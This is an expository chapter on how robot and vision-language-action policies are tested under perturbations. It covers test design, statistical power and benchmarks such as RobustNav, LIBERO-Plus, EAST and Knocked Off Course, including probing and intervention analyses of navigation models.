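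A more basic limitation of confidence sets is that they cover only errors in estimating the world that produced the data. After a million trials on dry floors, the set is tiny, and a wet floor lies far outside it. To cover changes after training, the designer has to base the set's size on other information, such as friction measurements on wet and dry tiles, the manufacturer's tolerances for the motors, or logs from many different buildings. The designer should also include only combinations of conditions that can occur together, as the parcel on the ramp illustrates.

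If no source establishes how large the uncertainty set should be, the designer can calculate the point at which the decision changes. In the two-route example, the estimate that 10 percent of floors are slippery may be wrong, but the short route has the higher average until the share passes 31 percent. The designer then only needs to know whether a share that high is plausible, which is much easier to establish than the exact figure. For larger problems, the designer can solve for several set sizes and compare the loss under nominal conditions with the gain in the worst case. A set is too large if the policy gives up useful performance to guard against conditions that the engineers can rule out.

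## Designing a perturbation test

A perturbation test runs a trained policy with and without a controlled change and compares the results. Designers need to measure how the policy performs under changed conditions before they can apply a criterion such as average or worst-case return.

*RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) is an early example of such a test for simulated robots that navigate apartments. The robots move forward in steps of 0.25 meters and turn in steps of 30 degrees. In the PointNav task, a robot has a position sensor and must stop within 0.2 meters of given coordinates. In ObjectNav, it has no position sensor and must find an object such as a television. The researchers trained the policies under nominal conditions, then tested them in 15 unfamiliar apartments with seven perturbations of the camera image and four of the robot's movement. Each condition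 had about 1,100 episodes. The table gives some of the success rates in percent. For image perturbations with several severity levels, it shows results at the highest level.

| Condition | PointNav, camera | PointNav, camera and depth sensor | ObjectNav, camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 |
| Low light | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 |
| Speckle noise | 67.4 | 98.7 | 9.0 |
| Narrower field of view | 42.5 | 89.1 | 9.8 |
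| Dirt or water on the lens | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 |
| Sideways drift | 95.7 | 93.4 | 29.7 |
| One turning direction fails | 20.6 | 20.6 | 4.2 |

The depth sensor worked perfectly while the camera image deteriorated. Its column therefore shows how much a second, intact sensor helps, not what happens when depth readings fail. *NavTrust* (2026), a later benchmark, corrupts depth readings and verbal instructions as well, and LIBERO-Plus applies similar tests to VLAs.

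### From a list of changes to a curve

The tester starts by listing the changes the robot is likely to meet in deployment. The logs and manufacturers' tolerances that help to size an uncertainty set are better sources for this list than the options a simulator offers. For the delivery robot, the list might include wet tiles, parcels of up to ten kilograms, a camera that has slipped on its mount and a worn motor. Results from image recognition are a poor guide to which changes matter most. In the RobustNav experiments, speckle noise cut an image classifier's accuracy from 70 to 8 percent and dirt on the lens cut it to 20 percent, but dirt harmed the PointNav robot much more than speckle noise did.

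Each change then needs to be tested at several severities, expressed in physical units where possible. RobustNav's drift sends the robot 10 degrees off course, or about 4.3 centimeters sideways per step. Its constant bias makes each step 5, 10 or 15 centimeters too long or too short. An engineer can measure a real robot and see where it falls on these scales. This is harder with RobustNav's blur, whose levels, from 1 to 5, don't correspond to any particular lens or speed. The severities should range from nominal conditions to somewhat beyond the worst the engineers expect.

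The tester should next check that the task is still solvable. A robot that can no longer turn left can still face any direction by turning right, though this may take up to eleven turns. The longest PointNav routes are 9.6 meters, or about 39 forward steps, and the robot is allowed 300 actions, so it usually has time for the extra turns. The success rate of 20.6 percent is therefore mostly a failure of the policy. Where geometry can't show whether the episodes are solvable, the tester can have a reference attempt them, such as a human operator or a policy trained on that perturbation. If the reference succeeds, the episode is solvable, though an episode it fails may be solvable too. Chattopadhyay and colleagues retrained their PointNav policy under four of the image perturbations for about 166,000 steps. It then succeeded in 91.8 percent of episodes with dirt on the lens, but only 72.9 percent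 with the narrower view.

The tester should also keep whole kinds of change out of training, not only the higher severities of familiar ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues ask users of the benchmark not to train on its perturbations, and one of their experiments shows why. Training with randomly cropped, shifted and recolored images raised success with the narrower view from 42.5 to 71.7 percent, probably because a cropped image resembles a narrow view. The same training lowered success with dirt on the lens from 33.6 to 23.9 percent. A tester who had held out only the strongest crops would have wrongly concluded that the training improved robustness in general.

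Some combinations of perturbations also belong in the held-out set. The PointNav robot succeeded in 62.7 percent of episodes with speckle noise and random variation in step length together. If each perturbation had removed the same proportion of successes as it did alone, the robot would have succeeded in 64.6 percent, so these two barely interacted. Others may interact strongly. For example, a robot might stop in time on a wet floor or with a heavy parcel, but not under both conditions at once.

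Each perturbed run should be paired with a nominal run that uses the same random seed, so that both start from the same place with the same furniture. Separate random streams for the layout, the disturbance and the policy prevent an extra random draw in one from changing the others. A physical robot has no seed, but the tester can return objects to marked positions and alternate nominal and perturbed runs, so that a draining battery affects both equally. Policies that adapt during deployment also need a control run in which they adapt without any perturbation. In the RobustNav experiments, one adaptation method reduced success from 98.5 to 37.3 percent when nothing was perturbed.

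Finally, the tester plots success rate against severity, with an interval around each point. Suppose two delivery robots both succeed in 95 percent of runs on a dry floor and 50 percent on the slipperiest one. One robot's success rate may fall steadily, while the other's stays at 94 percent until the braking distance doubles and then drops abruptly. The curves show this difference and the highest severity at which each robot meets a required success rate.

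Other measurements help explain the curve. RobustNav multiplies each success by the shortest route length divided by the length of the route taken, capped at 1. Under a noise model based on a real robot, PointNav success fell only from 98.8 to 96.0 percent, but this score fell from 83.1 to 67.8 because the robot took longer routes. In ObjectNav, many robots reached the object but did not stop. Stopping them automatically within range added 7.1 percentage points under nominal conditions and 13.9 under combined blur and drift, so part of the drop came from worse decisions about when to stop.

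### Points lost and share lost

Speckle noise lowered the PointNav robot's success rate by 31 percentage points and the ObjectNav robot's by 22. Relative to nominal success, the ObjectNav robot lost more, 71 percent compared with 32 percent for PointNav. The drop in percentage points can understate how fragile a policy is because it cannot exceed the nominal success rate, which was only 31 percent for ObjectNav.

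The absolute drop in success rate suits an operator who needs to know how many deliveries will fail. The relative loss is more useful for comparing tasks of different difficulty, but it becomes erratic when nominal success is low. If nominal success is 5 percent, a drop of two points is a relative loss of 40 percent. For a very reliable system, the ratio of perturbed to nominal failure rates can be more informative than either measure. Low light, for example, reduced PointNav success by less than five points but made failures almost five times as frequent. Reporting the nominal and perturbed success rates and the number of trials lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

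### Random sampling and searching for failures

Testing a policy in randomly chosen conditions shows roughly how often it fails, provided the tester draws the conditions from a realistic distribution. Random testing is inefficient at finding rare failures. If a policy fails in 1 percent of conditions, 50 random trials have a 61 percent chance of missing the problem, and the tester needs about 300 trials for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

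A search looks for failures deliberately. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, search inside a world model that predicts video. The model begins with random noise and refines it into a video. For given past images and actions, the initial noise ε completely determines which future the model generates. Choosing a robust action a then becomes a problem of the same form as the robust Bellman equation:

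minₐ max_ε C( f(ε, past observations, a) )

Here f is the world model and C is a score for how clearly the video shows a harmful outcome. A vision-language model receives the video and a description such as "the coffee beans spill", and C is the log probability it gives to "yes" minus that of "no". StressDream repeatedly adjusts the noise to raise C. A second term keeps the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise, because otherwise the search drifts toward videos of impossible events.

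Seo and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car whose steering command reversed at random in 20 percent of steps. Since they knew the true dynamics, they could calculate which trajectories might hit an obstacle. StressDream detected most of these with few false alarms. Without the second term, it also reported many impossible collisions. They then tested it with a world model of a robot arm on 100 recorded failures. With steering, 94 percent of the failures appeared in the predicted videos, compared with 54 percent with unsteered sampling. All 100 cases were failures, so this result does not measure false alarms. Retraining a VLA with less weight on demonstrations that failed in the steered videos raised its success rate from 39 to 71 percent, in tests of 20 runs per task.

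StressDream can find only outcomes that the world model can generate, and KL sets have a similar limitation. A driving model that had not been trained on collisions could not produce them even when steered toward them. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence of safety if the model's training data contained few accidents.

When a tester searches for cases that make a policy fail, the share of failures depends on how hard the tester searched, so it should not be read as the failure rate in deployment. Noise also makes the worst setting look worse than it is. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 90 percent in each of 100 settings, and the tester runs each setting ten times. There is a 72 percent chance that at least one setting will show six or fewer successes. The tester should therefore rerun the worst setting with new seeds before reporting it.

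### Agents that train in the changed world

In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) trained two agents that learn world models, DreamerV3 and STORM, under the disturbance rather than introducing it only at test time. Both agents trained for 100,000 steps in each version of four Atari games, with three random seeds. The results therefore show how well the agents learn in a random world, not how they cope with an unexpected change.

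STORI distinguishes five types of randomness:

- The game sometimes replaces the agent's action with a random one.
- Random events occur whatever the agent does, as when a ball in Breakout bounces off a block without destroying it.
- The rules change during an episode, which the benchmark calls concept drift.
- The screen contains the relevant information, but the agent has to learn to extract it. This is the ordinary game, so it serves as the baseline.
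- Important information is missing, for instance because half of the screen is dark.

In Breakout, DreamerV3 averaged 60.7 points in the ordinary game, 8.7 when the game replaced 30 percent of its actions, and 13.8 when a quarter of its hits did not count. STORM's average fell from 24.2 to 9.2 and 16.4 under the same two changes. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because the best possible score also falls when hits stop counting. The comparison includes no reference player, so we can't tell how much of the loss is unavoidable. DreamerV3's average in the ordinary game is also uncertain, with a spread of 41.9 points around the mean.

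Barsainyan and colleagues also examined the world models directly in BankHeist, a game about robbing banks in a series of cities. In one version, the robber is occasionally teleported to another city. Over 1,000 steps with the same action, this increased the measured variance of the game's states by about 300, while the variance the models predicted rose by less than 0.02. The models seem to have ignored the teleportation, but this is little evidence about how well they are calibrated, because teleportation has a probability of 0.001 per step and so happens only once in 1,000 steps on average. After a change of rules, prediction losses rose about sevenfold for DreamerV3 and fivefold for STORM.

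Another test compared predictions that started from a clear view of the city with predictions that started from an obscured one. DreamerV3's error was 1.15 higher on average after an obscured start, and Barsainyan and colleagues conclude that it relies heavily on complete observations. But most of that average difference comes from one of the six comparisons, where the difference was 6.02. The other five average 0.17.

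### Simulator and hardware

A simulator can repeat an episode exactly, run thousands of trials overnight and simulate falls without damaging a robot. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) injects eight kinds of fault into a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a physical system, to test two policies on six tasks for a two-armed robot. The faults include hiding an object from the camera, swapping two objects in the instruction, changing friction, delaying one arm and releasing an object before the other hand has grasped it.

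Before each run, EAST checks that the fault applies to the task and leaves the task meaningful. A test counts only if the execution log shows that the fault took effect. Tian and colleagues also ran 1,600 controls in which the fault code was active but changed nothing. None of them produced a false report of a safety violation, which rules out the testing software as the source of the violations.

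The framework judges safety separately from task success. In one experiment, the robot violated a safety rule in 182 of 515 valid tests. It still completed its task in 82 of those 182, so a success rate alone would have counted them as good runs. In one case, the robot released an object in the wrong position after an instruction fault, then continued and met the task's success condition.

Neither a high failure rate nor broad coverage is enough to make a test thorough. A simple rule-based method produced violations in 41 percent of its valid tests, compared with 35 percent for EAST, but it covered only 12 of the 74 possible combinations of task, policy and fault. EAST generated tests for all 74 and obtained valid evidence for 63. Random selection from the permitted faults covered fewer combinations than EAST but found more distinct patterns of failure, 39 compared with 27.

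Simulation's main weakness is that it may leave out the physics that matters. RobustNav's simulator could not give different floors different friction, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues varied the length of each step instead. This reproduces a robot that covers the wrong distance, but not one that keeps sliding after it brakes. Tian and colleagues warn that contact forces, sensing and the timing of controllers can all differ on a real robot. A practical compromise is to test widely in simulation and repeat a few conditions on hardware, including nominal conditions, some moderate severities and the point where the simulated curve begins to fall. The *NavTrust* project, for example, also ran its improved navigation models on a physical robot. If a real robot fails at a much lower severity than the simulated one, the tester should not trust the rest of the simulated curve.

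### How many trials are enough

Suppose the delivery robot succeeds in 45 of 50 nominal runs and 40 of 50 runs on a wet floor. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for each underlying success rate. For an observed rate p in n trials, with z = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 79 to 96 percent for the dry floor and 67 to 89 percent for the wet one. Fifty trials leave a great deal of uncertainty, so the wide overlap doesn't prove that the floors are equivalent. Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of runs as independent, gives p = 0.26.

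Pairing helps because only pairs with different results carry information about the change. In the most favorable case for detecting an effect, all 40 episodes that succeeded on the wet floor also succeeded on the dry one, and the only differing pairs are five losses (success on the dry floor, failure on the wet one). If the wet floor made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The chance that all five go the same way would then be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A sixth loss with no gains would bring it to 0.031. Totals of 45 and 40 could also come from ten losses and five gains, for which p = 0.30, so the tester has to report the losses and gains as well as the totals.

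A difference of five percentage points takes far more trials. Let δ be the difference and d the share of pairs with different results. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 level, the number of pairs is roughly

n = [ 1.96 √d + 0.84 √(d − δ²) ]² / δ²

If success falls from 90 to 85 percent and every differing pair is a loss, d is 0.05 and the test needs about 160 pairs. If the same drop comes from losses in 10 percent of pairs and gains in 5 percent, it needs about 470. If the two runs in a pair are no more alike than unrelated runs, pairing doesn't help, and the test needs about 690 runs in each condition. Doing this many runs is routine in simulation but laborious on a robot that needs someone to reset the room after each one.

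These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. RobustNav's 1,100 episodes come from only 15 apartments, and episodes in the same apartment share its furniture and lighting. If outcomes within an apartment had a correlation of 0.05, the 1,100 episodes would carry about as much information as 240 independent ones. Tian and colleagues account for this dependence in their comparison of methods by resampling whole blocks of tests that share a task, a policy and a repetition. In another experiment, they replayed eight cases ten times each with new policy seeds, and all 80 replays reproduced the original behavior. The Wilson interval would be 95 to 100 percent if the replays were 80 independent trials, but it widens to 68 to 100 percent when based on the eight cases sampled.

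Testing many perturbations makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent tests at the 0.05 level, there is about a 40 percent chance of at least one significant result even if no perturbation has any effect. The Holm correction, which Tian and colleagues use, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. A claim about a training method also needs several separately trained policies, because running more episodes with a single policy doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

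### A success rate of 96 percent

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA so far. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line required. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96 percent of the time, but that the company did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or how fast the line ran.

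A measured success rate of 96 percent is more precise with more trials. With 48 successes in 50 trials, the 95 percent interval runs from 87 to 99 percent, and with 960 in 1,000 it runs from 95 to 97 percent. The rate also depends on what counts as a success. If 96 percent is the rate for single brackets and errors are independent, a container of ten brackets would be entirely correct only about two-thirds of the time.

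A nominal figure also doesn't show the slope of the curve. When the lighting changes or an oily bracket slips in its hand, a robot with a 96 percent success rate might drop to 94 percent or to 40 percent. 宋 also reports that the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real production line. That comparison between two sets of conditions is useful, but it would need both success rates to count as a test result. Success on one task doesn't predict success on others, either. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists the same model's success rates as 93 percent for closing a toolbox, 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

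### How a test can mislead

Unsolvable episodes make every policy look fragile. If a blocked corridor makes 20 of 100 deliveries impossible, a perfect policy scores 80 percent. The tester should identify and remove such episodes before seeing any policy's results, because removing them afterward makes it easy to excuse ordinary failures.

Faults can also differ in how often the policy meets the dangerous situation they are meant to create, and this unequal exposure is harder to notice. In a test of 1,600 runs with EAST, every fault took effect, but the policy met the intended situation in only 1,230 runs. A changed friction value, for example, has no consequences if the robot never grasps the object. Changing friction and moving an object each led to safety violations in 34 percent of runs. However, the policies met the intended situation in 166 of 200 runs with changed friction and 116 of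 200 with a moved object, so the violation rates per exposed run were 41 and 59 percent. The tester should report both rates, because the rate per exposed run can also mislead. If a weak policy drops the object early in some runs, those runs never reach the difficult part, and only its better runs are counted.

Some policies learn to avoid the disturbance. In a version of BankHeist that hid the city blocks in 75 percent of frames, DreamerV3 scored 850 points, compared with 562 in the ordinary game, while STORM's score fell from 1,016 to 43. Barsainyan and colleagues found that DreamerV3 stayed near the city gates and moved between cities to rob the nearest banks, which kept it away from most of the hidden streets. Avoidance is a good strategy if it is also possible in the real world. A delivery robot that detours around wet floors is useful, but its success rate doesn't measure how well it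 drives on them.

Tuning on the test conditions inflates the result even if the policy never trains on them. Suppose a team has 20 versions of a policy, all with a true success rate of 80 percent on wet floors, and tests each in 50 runs. The best version will score about 90 percent on average, by chance. The team can avoid this by choosing the version with one set of perturbations and reporting its results on another set used only once.

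## How end-to-end robot policies respond to perturbation

An end-to-end robot policy, such as a vision-language-action model (VLA), is a single network that maps sensor readings to motor commands. Most of what engineers know about its robustness comes from perturbation tests. In 2025, VLAs that succeeded in more than 90 percent of simulated tasks under normal conditions often failed after someone moved the camera or changed the arm's starting pose. The best models now handle these changes much better, but their performance still drops sharply in other tests.

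### LIBERO-Plus

LIBERO is a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as picking up a can of soup. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, turned these tasks into 10,030 variants, which cover seven kinds of change:

- The camera moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene or turns by 2 to 10 degrees.
- The arm starts with different joint angles.
- Unfamiliar objects appear on the table, or the target object lies somewhere else.
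- The light changes in color, direction or brightness, or the shadows disappear.
- The walls, table or floor have a different texture.
- Blur or other noise degrades the images.
- The instruction has a different wording.

The success rate of π0, a widely used VLA, fell from 94.2 percent under nominal conditions to 53.6 percent over all variants. The rate was 13.8 percent with a changed camera and 6.0 percent with a changed starting pose. OpenVLA's success rate fell from 76.5 to 15.6 percent, and that of OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version, fell from 97.1 to 69.6 percent.

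The benchmark calls the starting-pose category "robot", and *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports it as "robot embodiment". These labels are misleading because only the arm's starting position changes, while its shape, mass, joints and motors stay the same. A high score in this category is not evidence that a policy can handle a longer arm, a weak motor or a lost limb.

The camera category is also narrow. *ViewDreamer* (2026) points out that LIBERO-Plus moves only the camera that watches the scene from outside and leaves the one on the robot's wrist in place. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 56.4 percent of the camera variants, but a version without the wrist camera succeeded in only 10.4 percent. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera, three models with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43 to 67 percent of tasks. The camera score therefore partly measures how well a policy can rely on a second,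 intact camera.

Further experiments suggested that policies appeared to cope well with reworded instructions because they were largely ignoring them. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks when the instruction was blank. When Fei and colleagues changed the target named in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. A policy can seem robust to changes in an input because it doesn't use that input. To rule this out, a tester should include some changes that ought to alter the policy's behavior.

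In tests with 2,000 trials per condition, OpenVLA-OFT consistently succeeded less often under two simultaneous changes than expected from the effect of each change alone. In RobustNav, by contrast, speckle noise and step-length changes barely interacted.

### Current scores

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In October 2026, X-Era AI Lab's *E0.5* (2026) reported 88.8 percent on LIBERO-Plus and *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8 percent, both with world-action models. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured 80.0 percent for a version of the VLA ABot-M0. In late November, *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reached 94.6 percent with a fairly small VLA. The table includes only models that learned the LIBERO tasks from the standard, unperturbed demonstrations, though some also trained on other robot data.

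| Model | Overall success, % | Two weakest categories, % |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA (2025) | 15.6 | Camera 0.8, starting pose 3.5 |
| π0 (2025) | 53.6 | Starting pose 6.0, camera 13.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025) | 69.6 | Starting pose 31.9, camera 56.4 |
| ABot-M0, tested by Ma and colleagues | 80.0 | Starting pose 60.8, camera 65.7 |
| *ΔWAM* | 87.8 | Layout 58.4, camera 60.9 |
| *E0.5* | 88.8 | Starting pose 83.7, camera 84.4 |
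| *CogACT2* | 94.6 | Layout 90.2, camera 91.1 |

The overall figure for ΔWAM is doubtful. Its seven category scores average about 83 percent when weighted by the number of variants in each category, so either the total or at least one category score must be wrong. The 2025 figures may also exaggerate how fragile some models were. A rerun of π0 listed in *ΔWAM* scored 69.4 percent overall and 61.0 percent on camera changes, far above the original 53.6 and 13.8. Results reported under the same model name can evidently depend considerably on the training run or the test setup.

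More than one approach seems to improve robustness. CogACT2 was pretrained on about 9,800 hours of demonstrations from several kinds of robot. It expresses movements relative to the camera instead of the robot's base, which makes data from different camera positions easier to combine. However, the robot has to know where its camera is to act on these predictions, so a camera that slips unnoticed could still misdirect the arm. E0.5 used no robot pretraining. It started from a network that reconstructs 3D scenes and learned to predict the scene's future geometry along with the actions. On another benchmark, predicting future instead of present geometry raised success in randomized scenes from 16.6 to 29.4 percent.

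High nominal scores still don't guarantee robustness. *NF-VLA* (November 2026) succeeds in 98.4 percent of standard LIBERO tasks but only 72.6 percent of LIBERO-Plus variants. *Leap-VLA* falls from 80.4 percent at the easiest of LIBERO-Plus's five difficulty levels to 53.3 percent at the hardest. These levels reflect how often four reference models failed, not a physical quantity.

Models trained on perturbed data need a separate comparison, because their scores partly measure how well they learned the tested changes. *X-World* (2026) leaves one such model out of its results for this reason. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful demonstrations from perturbed scenes, which raised its overall score from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. Success rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent with a changed camera, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent with a changed starting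 pose.

*Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists two more models in this group, which scored 86.2 and 88.0 percent. The first scored 1.8 percentage points higher than its starting model, π0.5, over the same 10,030 episodes. On one group of tasks, three training runs of the method scored between 92.1 and 93.9 percent. That spread is as large as the overall gain, although all three runs beat π0.5's score of 91.0 percent.

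Training a policy to handle one kind of change can also make it worse at handling others. *Label-free Self-repair of Visual Fragility in World Action Models* (2026) compared several ways of retraining a model to handle new backgrounds. One targeted method improved success with new backgrounds without substantial losses elsewhere, but with alternatives that used the same training budget, success fell by 7 to 25 percentage points on changes in lighting, layout, camera, wording and starting pose.

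The strong results on LIBERO-Plus don't carry over to every related test. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the same tasks in different ways, E0.5 succeeded in 23 percent of episodes with changed object positions and 22 percent with changed tasks, while π0.5 succeeded in 21 and 1 percent. On a real humanoid robot, unfamiliar objects and arrangements lowered E0.5's success rate from 100 to 73 percent and π0.5's from 77 to 47 percent, with 30 trials per condition.

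### Disturbed actions

Unlike LIBERO-Plus, *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also perturbs the robot's commands after the policy has chosen them. Five of its 17 perturbations do this, for example by adding random noise, a constant bias or sudden spikes. Six others affect the images, three the surroundings and three the instruction.

Action execution was the most fragile part. Action noise of 2.5 percent of the permitted range cut π0's success rate to 52.4 percent, and noise of 5 percent made it fail completely. Guo and colleagues note that research on robust reinforcement learning, including the work of Tessler and colleagues, often uses noise at least that strong.

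They attribute the difference to how the policies learned. A VLA trained to imitate a fixed set of demonstrations may have had no examples of recovering from a mistake. Suppose it makes a serious mistake with a small probability ε at each of T steps. If it can't recover, a mistake at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is about εT²/2. If it recovers within a step, the expected number is about εT. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, that is 5 spoiled steps without recovery and 0.1 with it. An agent that learns by trial and error encounters the results of its own mistakes and can practice correcting them.

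Noise levels expressed as percentages of a range are only roughly comparable between images and actions. Changing every pixel by 5 percent barely alters what a camera image shows, but a 5 percent error in the arm's movement may make it miss a handle. Some action noise may also make a task impossible for any policy. The result shows that π0 needs accurate execution, but it is weaker evidence that π0 handles actions less well than images.

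Guo and colleagues tested BYOVLA, a method that improves a policy's vision by using other AI models to find and replace distracting parts of the image. It raised success with dead pixels by 22.3 percentage points, but the average gain across all image perturbations was only 4.0 points, and it made no difference under other kinds of perturbation.

Their own remedy, also called RobustVLA, retrains the policy against errors in both its actions and its inputs. π0 generates an action by starting with random numbers and moving them gradually toward a suitable action. During training, a loss measures how far the predicted direction of this movement is from the correct one. RobustVLA searches for the small error δ in a demonstrated action that increases the loss most, and then minimizes

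loss(action) + λ × max loss(action + δ)

where the maximum is over all errors δ up to a fixed size and λ sets the weight of the disturbed version. The loss is a reasonable substitute for the success rate, which would be too slow to measure at every step: in a pilot study, the two had a correlation of −0.95. For the inputs, the method trains the policy to choose the same action when an image or instruction changes but its meaning does not. An algorithm keeps track of which perturbations do the most harm and selects those more often.

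On LIBERO, RobustVLA improved average success over the 17 perturbations by 12.6 percentage points for π0 and 10.4 for OpenVLA. On a real arm under four kinds of perturbation, it beat π0 by 65.6 points when both had 25 demonstrations, and by 30 points when both had 100. Because the method still trains on recorded observations, it can make the policy less sensitive to errors in the recorded actions, but it doesn't train it on the observations that would have followed a disturbed action.

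### Moving the robot instead of the pixels

A bump or a worn wheel changes a robot's position and therefore its next camera image, which gives a policy evidence it could use to correct its course. *Knocked Off Course* (Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested whether three VLAs do this while following a person through simulated buildings.

Uni-NaVid, the largest of the three models, chooses among fixed commands that move it 0.187 meters or turn it 9 degrees. LightNav-0 and OmTrackVLA plan short paths and take smaller steps. The tests used 2,102 episodes from three collections of indoor scenes. The researchers paired every disturbed run with an undisturbed one and applied the same disturbances to all three models, at several severities. After each command, the simulator moved or turned the robot a little further, and the camera recorded the view from where it ended up.

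Three disturbances acted throughout the episode. A steady push moved the robot in the same direction, as on a slope. A drive-train bias, as a worn wheel might cause, turned it the same way whenever it drove forward. Gusts pushed it in changing directions that averaged to zero. At the highest severity, the pushes were about 9 centimeters per step and the bias was 4.3 degrees. Two other disturbances turned the robot until the person was out of view, one between consecutive images and the other over several images.

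The table shows the percentage of nominal successes that each model lost at the highest severity. The last two rows count only episodes in which the disturbance took place.

| | Uni-NaVid | LightNav-0 | OmTrackVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal success rate, % | 61.6 | 91.5 | 78.0 |
| Lost under a steady push | 66 | 47 | 59 |
| Lost under a drive-train bias | 54 | 7 | 80 |
| Lost under gusts | 36 | 19 | 33 |
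| Lost after a sudden turn | 81 | 91 | 95 |
| Lost after a gradual turn | 69 | 44 | 90 |

Under the same steering fault, LightNav-0 lost 7 percent of its successes and OmTrackVLA lost 80 percent. The fault acted on 80 percent of LightNav-0's steps and 57 percent of Uni-NaVid's, yet Uni-NaVid lost far more of its successes, so differences in exposure don't explain LightNav-0's result. A test with only one type of disturbance could have ranked the models misleadingly, because Uni-NaVid did worse than OmTrackVLA under the steady push but better under the drive-train bias.

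Steady pushes harmed performance more than gusts of the same size in every model. Without correction, 100 pushes of 9 centimeters move a robot 9 meters if they are all in the same direction, but typically only about 0.9 meters if each direction is random and independent. Successive gusts in the test were correlated, so they canceled out less than independent pushes would, but they were still easier for the robot to handle than a constant push.

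Sudden turns harmed all three models more than any other disturbance. Gradual turns did less harm, probably because the robot could see which way the person was leaving the picture. LightNav-0 benefited most, and often kept the person in view by turning back during the disturbance.

### Tracing the motion through the network

These success rates don't show why the policies failed to correct their course. The networks might not have detected the motion, might have lost the information partway through, or might have kept it without using it. Zlotnikov and colleagues traced the information through each network to distinguish these possibilities.

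They first examined the visual features, the numbers that a network computes from each image. They trained a separate predictor, called a probe, to estimate the camera's motion from the features of two consecutive images. The probe was trained only on undisturbed runs, but for all three models it could detect forward and sideways motion that the robot had not commanded. For Uni-NaVid and OmTrackVLA, it worked better when given a direct comparison of matching image patches than when given the two sets of features side by side. The features therefore contained evidence of the motion, mostly in how one image related to the next.

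To save computation, Uni-NaVid and OmTrackVLA store the current image in memory as an 8 × 8 grid of features but reduce each recent past image to a 2 × 2 grid. Reducing only the previous image this way removed at least half of the information about small motions that the probe could read. Tests with real video gave similar results. LightNav-0, which processes its two latest images together and doesn't compress the earlier one, was the most resistant to steady pushes and gusts, but the experiments don't prove that this design is the reason.

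With the previous image compressed to 2 × 2, a probe still identified the direction of large rotations in 78 to 85 percent of cases. The direction was also readable at the decision state, the internal state from which the network produces its next action. For OmTrackVLA, it was readable there through the turn the model was planning. Zlotnikov and colleagues used only rotations that did not follow a turn command, so the probe couldn't infer the direction from the command.

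A follow-up experiment tested whether knowing the direction of the rotation would help. After the person disappeared, a simple controller took over and turned the robot back, using only movements available to the policy. One version of the controller was given the true direction of the rotation, and the other guessed. For every model in every scene collection, the robot was more likely to find the person again within 20 steps when the controller had the true direction. The robots were thus physically able to recover, but without the controller, the policies made their first turn after a sudden rotation in the correct direction only slightly more often than chance.

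A probe can read information that the network never uses, so the last test intervened on the network itself. The researchers created a mirrored copy of each rotation, with all earlier images unchanged, and copied parts of the network's internal state from the mirrored run into the original. If Dₑ is the change in the robot's turn caused by mirroring event e, and Δₑ is the change caused by copying one part of the state, that part's share of the effect is

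M = Σ sign(Dₑ) Δₑ / Σ |Dₑ|

For example, if mirroring changes a turn by 10 degrees and copying one part changes it by 0.3 degrees in the same direction, M is 3 percent. Copying the whole decision state gave an M of 73 to 100 percent at its strongest. Copying only the component from which the probe read the direction gave an M below 3 percent at every layer, and at most 5 percent at the final state when the person was out of view. Removing that component changed the share of correct turns by at most one percentage point.

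The turn depended mainly on where the person appeared in the image, which is of little use once the person has disappeared. The intervention tested only a linear direction in the network's state, so the policies may have used the rotation in a more complicated way. But their first turns after a sudden rotation were nearly random, which suggests they made little effective use of it.

### Fine-tuning the tracker

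Zlotnikov and colleagues then retrained Uni-NaVid in four ways, with an amount of data equal to 1.7 percent of its original training set:

- *Base* added examples with random rotations.
- *Decompress* also kept the previous image at full 8 × 8 resolution.
- *Say* also trained the model to state its own motion and the person's side in words before choosing an action.
- *Commit* also penalized the model for repeating the same turn when the researchers swapped left and right in its statements.

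Starting from the same situation as the original model, the retrained versions succeeded 5 to 8 percentage points more often after a sudden turn and 12 to 22 points more often after a gradual one. None did worse under nominal conditions. *Commit* gained the most after a gradual turn, 21.5 points, but its nominal success also rose by 7.8 points, so some of its gain may reflect better tracking in general. Practice with rotations also explains part of the improvement, since *Base* alone gained 11.7 points after a gradual turn.

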